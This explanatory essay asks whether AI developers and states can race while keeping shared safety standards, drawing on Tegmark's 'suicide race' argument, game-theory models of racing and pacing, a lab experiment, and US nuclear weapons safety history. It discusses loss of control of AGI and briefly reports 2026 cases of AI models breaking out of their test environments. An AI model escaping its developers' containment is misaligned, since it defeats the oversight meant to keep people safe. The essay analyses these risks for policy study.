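# Can a race to deploy AI coexist with minimum shared safety standards?

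## The claim that rivals can race on tools and share basic safety rules

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and so are their governments. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The US government treats the contest as a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI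 wins," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*.

Competition does not always become the race to the bottom that critics fear, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do or may. Airlines compete on fares and routes while regulators hold all of them to the same airworthiness rules. A rule that every competitor must meet is a minimum standard. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. He argues that AI can be governed in the same way, and that states will adopt minimum standards out of self-interest once they understand what they are racing towards.

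### Tegmark's argument

In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Tegmark expects developers to build AGI before anyone works out how to control it or how to align it, that is, to give it goals that match people's interests and that survive as the system improves itself. His argument depends on that order, not on when AGI arrives. He writes that most work called alignment trains language models not to say bad things, which is a long way from making them not want bad things. The first AGI will also probably be a hybrid, a language model joined to memory, code tools and other programs, and research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. The leading companies put far less into control than into capability.

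This premise is a forecast, and Tegmark supports it partly by challenging anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. Two years later, in a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, conceded much of the point. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to have one. Smith (2026) reproduces the post in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

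If control does lag, the race is what Tegmark calls a suicide race, in which all sides lose massively if any one of them finishes, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He used the term "suicide race" again in November 2024, after a commission advising Congress proposed a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that the United States would strengthen itself by building tools for industry, science, health care and defence, and would weaken itself by losing control of AGI.

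Tegmark therefore thinks each state will stop its own companies from deploying AI they cannot control, even without a treaty. If finishing the race ruins whoever finishes it, a government does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. In Lisbon in November 2024, he said that the Chinese government likes its power and has no reason to let a Chinese company build something that would take it away, and that Washington is in the same position (Web Summit, *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*). In an interview for Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, he added that Americans would adopt standards for their own purposes and "not to appease China". He also distinguished the race between states from the one between American companies, which he thinks only national standards can stop.

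Companies then compete on what Tegmark calls tool AI, "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". They may deploy any tool that meets the national standard as fast as they like. He counts self-driving cars, drug discovery, customised education and today's military AI as tools. AGI doesn't qualify while nobody can control it, so companies can't deploy it until someone can, much as they can't sell a drug before it is approved. The company that solves control can sell the result at a great profit, which gives developers a reason to spend on the problem.

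The last step is international. Drug and aircraft regulators found it useful to consult their foreign peers and harmonise rules, partly because common rules make exports easier. Tegmark expects the same for AI. The United States and China would then share an interest in "jointly strong-arming" other countries, so that no company could move to a country with weak rules. In Lisbon he named North Korea as a country both would want to stop, and he predicted a treaty imposing a moratorium on AGI until somebody solves the control problem.

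### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Tegmark points out that states already regulate other products this way. An American company can sell a drug once it meets the standards of the Food and Drug Administration, and an aircraft once it meets those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Rules are much stricter for fentanyl than for hammers, and for the most dangerous products they are also quantitative. Drug makers, for example, must quantify benefits and side effects. Tegmark puts the risk of jet engine failure below one in a million per hour, and the risk of a reactor meltdown below one in a million per year. He wants quantitative guarantees for AGI as well, though he proposes neither a figure nor a method for setting one. He also wants the rules to cover development, as they do for biological work that could start a pandemic, because an uncontrollable system might do its damage before it went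 on sale.

The comparisons show that governments regulate their own industries without waiting for other countries to do the same. They are weaker evidence that national rules would be enough for AGI. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, so a country with strict rules protects its own patients even if its neighbours have no rules. An AGI that no one could control would be a shared hazard, meaning that one competitor's actions would create a risk of disaster for all of them. National standards would protect a country from its own developers but not from foreign ones. Countries harmonised their drug rules later, as a convenience, but the scheme for AGI depends on harmonisation and on some assurance that the other side is following its rules.

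### The entente strategy

Tegmark wrote against a rival plan, the "entente strategy", which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had advocated that same month in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this plan, "a coalition of democracies seeks to gain a clear advantage" in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Eventually, its adversaries would find it better to take the bargain than to fight. Amodei took the strategy's name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation.

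His main reason is political. He sees nothing in AI that inherently favours democracy, and he expects it to make propaganda and surveillance far more effective. "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate", he writes, so democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

A later version, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), adds an argument about safety. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers and warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, a comfortable lead allows more time for care and gives the United States more influence in safety talks with China. Anthropic supports such talks.

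Both camps therefore predict that a close race lowers safety, but they disagree about how trying to lead affects the race. Tegmark thinks that a Western sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that AI advances spread quickly to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later. They concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have kept their leaders ahead for decades. Anthropic rests its case on that kind of advantage, citing an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm NVIDIA in 2026. Yet Anthropic also puts American models just "several months" ahead, after years of export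 controls. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and the copying of American models through their outputs. Anthropic may be right that enforcement could widen the gap, but up to mid-2026 nobody had produced the lead that its strategy requires.

The two positions have moved closer on minimum standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei calls for binding third-party tests and for government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. He bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which is also one of Tegmark's examples. He still wants democracies to deny chips to their adversaries and to lead. As one reader commented under *The Hopium Wars*, the remaining disagreement depends on whether one fears loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule more. Someone who thinks a race is nearly certain to end in loss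 of control will want no race at all. But people can share much of Tegmark's alarm and still want to be ahead if they think that a careful leader would probably keep control and that a dictatorship armed with AI might never fall.

Others hold a blunter version of this view that involves little bargaining. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, instead of trying to win or slow it.

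### Four questions for the cases

States and firms have raced before, under dangers of many kinds. Four questions make those races comparable with Tegmark's claim:

1. Do the rivals believe that they share the danger?
2. Can people tell the dangerous activity from the permitted one?
3. Does a rival who believes in the danger still gain by cutting corners?
4. Can the others see a breach?

In Tegmark's account, states restrain themselves only once they believe they are in a suicide race rather than an arms race, so that belief has to come first. It has spread among developers, but less so among governments. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang, who was Meta's chief AI officer by November 2026, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving systems and asked the whole industry to change course. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary,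 Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Smith argues that China's leaders are not yet properly frightened either.

The second question concerns the shift from AGI to tools. To enforce a ban, inspectors must be able to tell which systems it covers. Tegmark draws the line at whether people can control a system, which is harder to determine than its size or purpose. Researchers disagree about whether this distinction can be maintained.

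A developer that accepts the danger may still cut corners if it thinks disaster is possible but not certain, and that its own haste adds only a little to the risk. Everyone bears that added risk, while the developer alone gains the customers and prestige. In a pure suicide race, by contrast, no one has anything to gain because finishing means ruin. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes American companies as being in this position in 2026, unable to slow down alone without losing ground to one another. Researchers have used formal models and an experiment to test how strong the temptation to cut corners is.

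The question about breaches is how one party can verify that another is keeping a rule. Rivals can agree on a rule while still competing. In November 2024, for example, Washington and Beijing agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But each side can see little of the other's command system, so it is hard to check that the promise is being kept. The Korea Times says a slowdown in AI should give time to build, among other things, ways to verify that no one is developing it covertly.

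### Three measures of safety

"Safety fell under competition" can mean that a developer spent less on safety, that it gave safety a smaller share of its money, staff or computing power, or that accidents increased. One of these measures can improve while another worsens, as the example of an invented company shows.

| | Before the race | During the race |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1 billion | $4 billion |
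| Spending on safety | $100 million | $200 million |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% |
| Uses of the product | 10 million | 40 million |
| Accidents | 40 | 80 |
| Accidents per million uses | 4 | 2 |

The company can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety budget, but a critic can correctly reply that safety has fallen from 10% to 5% of its total spending. Accidents have doubled even though each use of the product is half as risky as before, because the product is used four times as much.

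Whether the amount of safety work or its share of the total matters more depends on the kind of work. Some safety work produces knowledge that applies to every later system without further effort, as when an engineer finds the cause of a fault and publishes the fix. For this kind, the amount is the better measure, and a race that brings in money may help. Other safety work has to grow with capabilities. If every new capability needs its own tests, a developer that quadruples its capabilities but only doubles its testing falls behind, and the share shows this sooner. Tegmark's complaint that control lags behind capability concerns this second kind of work.

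Accident counts come closest to measuring what people care about, but they depend on who reports the accidents, and they work best for harms that are frequent and limited. The airline industry can learn from one crash how to prevent the next. But a suicide race ends with its first full accident, so the count would stay at zero until it was too late to be useful. That leaves near misses to count, such as the 2026 cases in which AI models broke out of the closed environments where their developers were testing them.

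## What models and an experiment say about racing under a shared danger

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it offers a simple model of the temptation to cut corners. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safety procedure or cut it and release sooner. The numbers are A's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and B's are symmetric.

| Cutting pays whatever B does | B keeps | B cuts |
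|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3 | 0 |
| A cuts | 4 | 1 |

A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the procedure. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The next case changes only the payoff for cutting alone, from 4 to 2.

| Cutting pays only if B cuts too | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3 | 0 |
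| A cuts | 2 | 1 |

If only one developer cuts the safety procedure, it still wins customers, but it bears enough of the added danger to end up worse off than if it had kept the procedure. Developer A will keep the procedure if it expects developer B to, and cut it if it expects B to cut it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Either both developers keep the procedure or both cut it. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both cut it.

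A race to the bottom can happen in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedies differ. In an assurance game, developers that trust each other will keep a minimum standard without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will sign the standard and then break it unless someone enforces it. Which game they are in depends on how much of the shared hazard falls on the developer that creates it, compared with what that developer gains by going first. The hazard's total size doesn't determine the game by itself.

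People may want a rule that they would not follow alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) describes such a case. It begins with a 1969 Newsweek report, published after a blow from a stick gravely injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Ice hockey players went without helmets out of vanity, and because many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he had not. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a compulsory rule in secret ballots.

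The players' reasons for not wearing helmets fit both games. Some believe that a helmet slows them down, so they gain by leaving it off whatever the others do. Others would wear one if they were sure that everyone else would. A compulsory rule helps both kinds of player.

With more than two competitors, it also matters how many must hold back before they benefit from doing so. Schelling calls this minimum number k. A group of k or more gains from its own restraint, though competitors outside the group gain more. Sometimes no group is large enough. Schelling points out that if enough whalers hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint. Likewise, a pact among a few AI developers would benefit its members only if there were enough of them to reach k.

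### Why developers cut safety when disaster would hit them too

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

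Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The price is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and price balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises with μ, because a large μ means that skill decides the race and skimping gains little. Setting μ at 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

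| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With five teams at full enmity, removing three teams lowers the danger at least as much as halving the enmity, and doing both lowers it most. Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

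*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of that critical size the market is on.

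Joining a race can be rational for a firm even when it expects a loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AGI brings disaster with probability 40 percent if three firms race, or 35 percent if only two do. In a disaster, every firm loses 10, including any that has dropped out. Otherwise the winner gains 9, and each racer is equally likely to win. Each of the three can expect 0.6 × 9 ÷ 3 − 0.4 × 10, which is −2.2. A firm that drops out can expect −3.5, since it is still exposed to the disaster but has no chance at the prize. All three would prefer that nobody raced, but none will drop out. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school at the University of Chicago, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation, because common limits relieve the pressure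 to match their rivals.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. A catastrophe would ruin both countries, whichever of them deployed AGI, so each would face the same loss whether it went first or let the other go first. The prize would still be a reason to go first. Warning shots (disasters short of ruin) would not deter either country, because the prize would remain.

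Tan's model is the most direct challenge to Tegmark's claim that states will hold back once they see that the race is suicidal. In the model, they see this and race anyway. But the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of a country's comparison between racing and holding back only if holding back leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The loss no longer cancels if holding back leads the rival to do the same or gives safety research more time.

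The models also differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), which predates his joint paper, Polborn finds that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones reduce recklessness. In his model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that extra teams can lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Merging developers therefore has less theoretical support than reducing what the winner gains over the losers.

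Competition does not always bring products out too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy later. The first to deploy gains a larger share of the market, but if the two systems are likely to have the same faults, each firm can wait and learn from its rival's experience. When tests before release are weak, both may wait for the other to experiment, and fewer systems come out than would maximise the firms' joint profits. When the first-mover advantage is strong, they deploy too soon. Sometimes each firm would wait if the other did, but rushes for fear that its rival will deploy first, as in the assurance game. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system to stop further harm, which fits a faulty product much better than an AGI that has escaped control.

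### When rivals slow down without a rule

When a race lasts for years, rivals can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh modelled such a race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). That month, the heads of several AI companies endorsed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, the maximum. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability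 at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β.

Measure time in years, and let g be 0.5 and α − β be 4 percent. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 4 percent a year. If both pace along the threshold, it grows by 2 percent. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so a 2 percent yearly chance of losing everything cancels the advantage. In general, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

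effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, possibly rising, one does.

This condition compares the two firms' combined payoffs, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can also be an equilibrium once it holds. Racing remains an equilibrium too until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 5 percent a year with α at 10 percent and β at 6 percent. When a rival races regardless, its progress hurts the leading firm whether or not the leader slows down, so a leader that slows down gives up growth at the full rate α. The next table gives the value of a firm that starts with a profit of 1 a year, assuming a discount rate of 5 percent and a constant hazard above the threshold.

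| Yearly hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 50 | Racing only |
| 3% | 33 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 33 | 14 | Pacing only |

Tegmark's prediction fits the bottom row, where fear of disaster restrains a leader even if its rival will not slow down. In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace but may still end up racing. Which row applies depends on the size of the hazard relative to the growth in profits. If α − β were 40 percent and α 100 percent, as might happen in a boom, the two cutoffs would rise to 20 and 50 percent a year, provided the firms also discounted the future much more heavily. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also gave weight to other people's losses, that would favour pacing.

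Pausing is also less attractive if capability is already far above the threshold, because firms forgo growth for years while the danger continues. With a hazard of 3 percent and the other figures as before, tied firms would wait up to about six years for safety research to catch up, but would race if it needed longer. Tegmark's premise that control lags far behind capability therefore strengthens the incentive to pause by raising the hazard, but weakens it by lengthening the wait.

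Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can then pretend to pace, race in private and build a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the lag can be nearly 12 years at a hazard of 3 percent, but only about 13 months at 2.1 percent, just above the cutoff. Hidden capabilities also make racing a possible equilibrium again at every level of hazard, including those in the bottom row of the table. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

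Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, which is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Publishing capabilities may therefore do harm in a race with no prospect of restraint, but become useful once rivals are ready to make their own restraint depend on what they learn.

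### A common speed or a larger safety budget

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates what a common speed for AI developers would achieve. In its model, three developers pass through a "takeoff" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research gets a developer through the takeoff sooner, which improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later hazard.

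In Gan's model, racing developers complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 6 percent. The 69 months and 6 percent are results of the model, but Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that 50 percent. Because the pace of the race is assumed, the model can show what would follow from it but not whether developers race that fast.

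Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month of delay must lower the total hazard before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to make up for being paid later. A racing developer requires 8.3 percent. Half a percentage point of the difference arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

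A mandatory safety share alone lowers the risk much less in this model. Raising it from 5 to 25 percent of each developer's computing power cuts the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, while combining the same share with a common speed cuts it to 4.1 percent. One reason is that developers speed up when the danger falls. They raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, the most the safety requirement allows. The other reason is that the faster race leaves roughly 16 months to gather safety knowledge, compared with 69 under the common speed. By Gan's formula, five times as much computing power for safety produces that knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast.

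Those figures overstate what a common rule could realistically achieve, because the rule nearly stops capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of computing power. No government is likely to impose that, and Gan doesn't count what customers would lose. He also tests a more plausible rule that can delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, and it lowers the risk only to 47 percent. The 25 percent safety share achieves about three-quarters of that reduction. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, but there is far less risk to remove.

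A developer achieves little by acting alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that a credible promise by one firm would slow the others. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize relative to what the losers keep, and the rivals speed up if the prize is small. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, and finds that it would not slow the race because it lets each company choose its own speed.

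### How people behaved in a simulated race

All of these results assume players who calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports an experiment with real people, recruited online and paired as rival technology companies. It analyses the choices of 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a 100-point prize, which tied players shared.

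A player who won or tied after making unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With the 90 percent maximum and a game of average length, a player facing an always-safe rival could expect about 12 points from always choosing Unsafe and 59 from playing safe. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, doing the same was slightly better than playing safe, by roughly 7 points to 5.

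Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered two main predictions. They expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, and people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. Neither held. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk predicted nothing. (The researchers added the 10 percent group later.)

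The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In one full statistical model, players who had been safe in the previous round were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a similar model that left out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates were reversed, with bigger leads associated with more Unsafe play. Because these analyses were exploratory, a new experiment would have to confirm them before anyone could say that falling behind causes recklessness.

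The experiment has a larger limitation as evidence about shared ruin, because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The results suggest that people match a rival's corner-cutting even when they may suffer for it themselves, but the experiment cannot show whether people would stop if cutting corners could ruin both sides. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads.

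### When the rival looks worse than the technology

Many supporters of the race accept that AI is dangerous but think a rival's victory would be worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. The objection is that someone who fears the rival enough will race no matter how dangerous the technology is.

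We can test this with invented payoffs. A country gets −100 if control of AGI is lost, −60 if its rival builds AGI and controls it, 20 if it builds AGI and controls it itself, and 0 if neither country builds AGI. We assume that the chance of losing control is the same whoever builds AGI, and that two racing countries are equally likely to finish first.

| A country's expected payoff | 50% chance of losing control | 10% chance of losing control |
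|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −40 | +8 |
| Both race | −60 | −28 |
| It holds back alone | −80 | −64 |

If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 50 percent, it is better only if the rival races, as in the assurance game. The switch comes at one in six. The 60 doesn't affect that threshold, because a country that races alone has no rival's victory to fear. A country that puts the danger from its own AGI above one in six has no reason to break a truce it is sure the rival is keeping, however much it fears the rival. Aschenbrenner and Tegmark could therefore agree about China and still disagree about racing, if one puts the chance of losing control above one in six and the other puts it below.

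The same holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where β measures how much a rival's progress harms a firm. Raising β while α stays the same lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible, because two firms that mostly cancel each other's gains have little to win by both racing. It does not change the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium, so more rivalry widens the range of hazards in which either pacing or racing can occur. If AGI promised decisive military superiority, countries would have a further reason for restraint, since one about to lose the race might attack or sabotage the leader before it finished.

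The more a country fears a rival's victory, the less suspicion of cheating it takes to make racing the better choice. With the payoffs in the table and a 50 percent chance of losing control, a country that suspects its rival of racing in secret still does better to hold back as long as it puts the probability of cheating below 67 percent. If the loss from a rival's victory were 200 instead of 60, making it worse than losing control, that limit would fall to 42 percent.

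## Nuclear weapons: safety devices added during an arms race

In most of the models above, competitors neglect safety because each keeps the gains from moving fast while all of them share the danger. But an accidental nuclear explosion mostly harms the country that owns the weapon, or an ally that hosts it. The United States therefore had a reason to make its weapons safer whatever the Soviet Union did. It added safety devices during three decades of the arms race, though often long after its own engineers had pointed out a danger. The two countries shared only part of the risk, which was that in a crisis either side might mistake an accident for an attack and start a war.

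### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always explodes when the president orders it to and never explodes otherwise. These demands conflict because a lock or switch that can stop an accidental explosion can also fail, or delay a crew, when the order comes. A bomb stored in pieces is very safe, but an enemy may destroy it before anyone can put it together.

Early American bombs had a simple protection against accidental nuclear explosions. Crews kept the capsule of plutonium or uranium apart from the explosives that would compress it, and joined the two only when they armed the bomb. In the late 1950s, the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material already inside. These were ready at once, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, planned to keep some bombers in the air with them at all times. Because of the race,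 the United States gave up this protection before engineers had a full substitute for it.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) presents declassified papers that show how officials judged the change. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and an officer briefing President Eisenhower said the probability approached zero. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, warned that a plane crash could set off a bomb's ordinary explosives and scatter plutonium without any nuclear explosion.

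Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, were less confident than the Joint Chiefs. Their survey of February 1959, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, put the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. Carlson thought that as long as the military needed weapons ready for use, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He asked for a single policy covering every hazard and a channel for the armed services to report every accident to the commission. The services had been reluctant to give him their accident data. He also argued that safety mattered militarily, because a nuclear accident might alarm the public and foreign governments so much that they would force the United States to reduce its readiness.

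General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, wrote that same month that the chance of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote", and that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction.

### Three bomber crashes

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). As the aircraft came apart, it pulled out pins meant to keep the bombs inert. One bomb's parachute opened and its firing mechanisms began to work in sequence, until a switch still set to "safe" stopped them. The other bomb fell freely and hit the ground so hard that its switch turned to "armed", but the impact also wrecked the contacts it needed to detonate.

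Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. Connecticut Public (2013) quotes his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. The National Security Archive adds that the same switch had failed in other incidents.

Goldsboro changed little at first. Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up a modification already under way, which removed the cords that had pulled out the pins. Bombers kept flying with nuclear weapons on board. In January 1966 one of them collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven crew members died. Ordinary explosives in some of its bombs went off and spread plutonium, as Strauss had warned eight years earlier. Another bomb lay in the Mediterranean for months before divers recovered it.

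Two years later, in January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One crew member died, and the plane's four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. The Pentagon then ended the armed flights, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The accidents in Spain and Greenland required long clean-ups and embarrassed two friendly governments, and they led Washington to reconsider its basic standards for nuclear safety.

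### One chance in a million

In March 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits for nuclear weapons safety. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by three scientists led by the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces them. A bomb's ordinary explosives must go off evenly around the nuclear material to cause a nuclear explosion, but in a crash they are likely to go off at a single point first. Under the limit that defines one-point safety, the chance that such a detonation produces a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The protection must also come from the weapon's design, not from a separate device.

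Two further limits cover premature detonation caused by faults in the weapon. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, or one in a million in an accident. Across 10,000 weapons, the first limit adds up to a lifetime risk of one in 100,000. If the weapons serve for ten years, that is one in a million per year for the whole arsenal, which is how Sandia's own history later expressed the standard.

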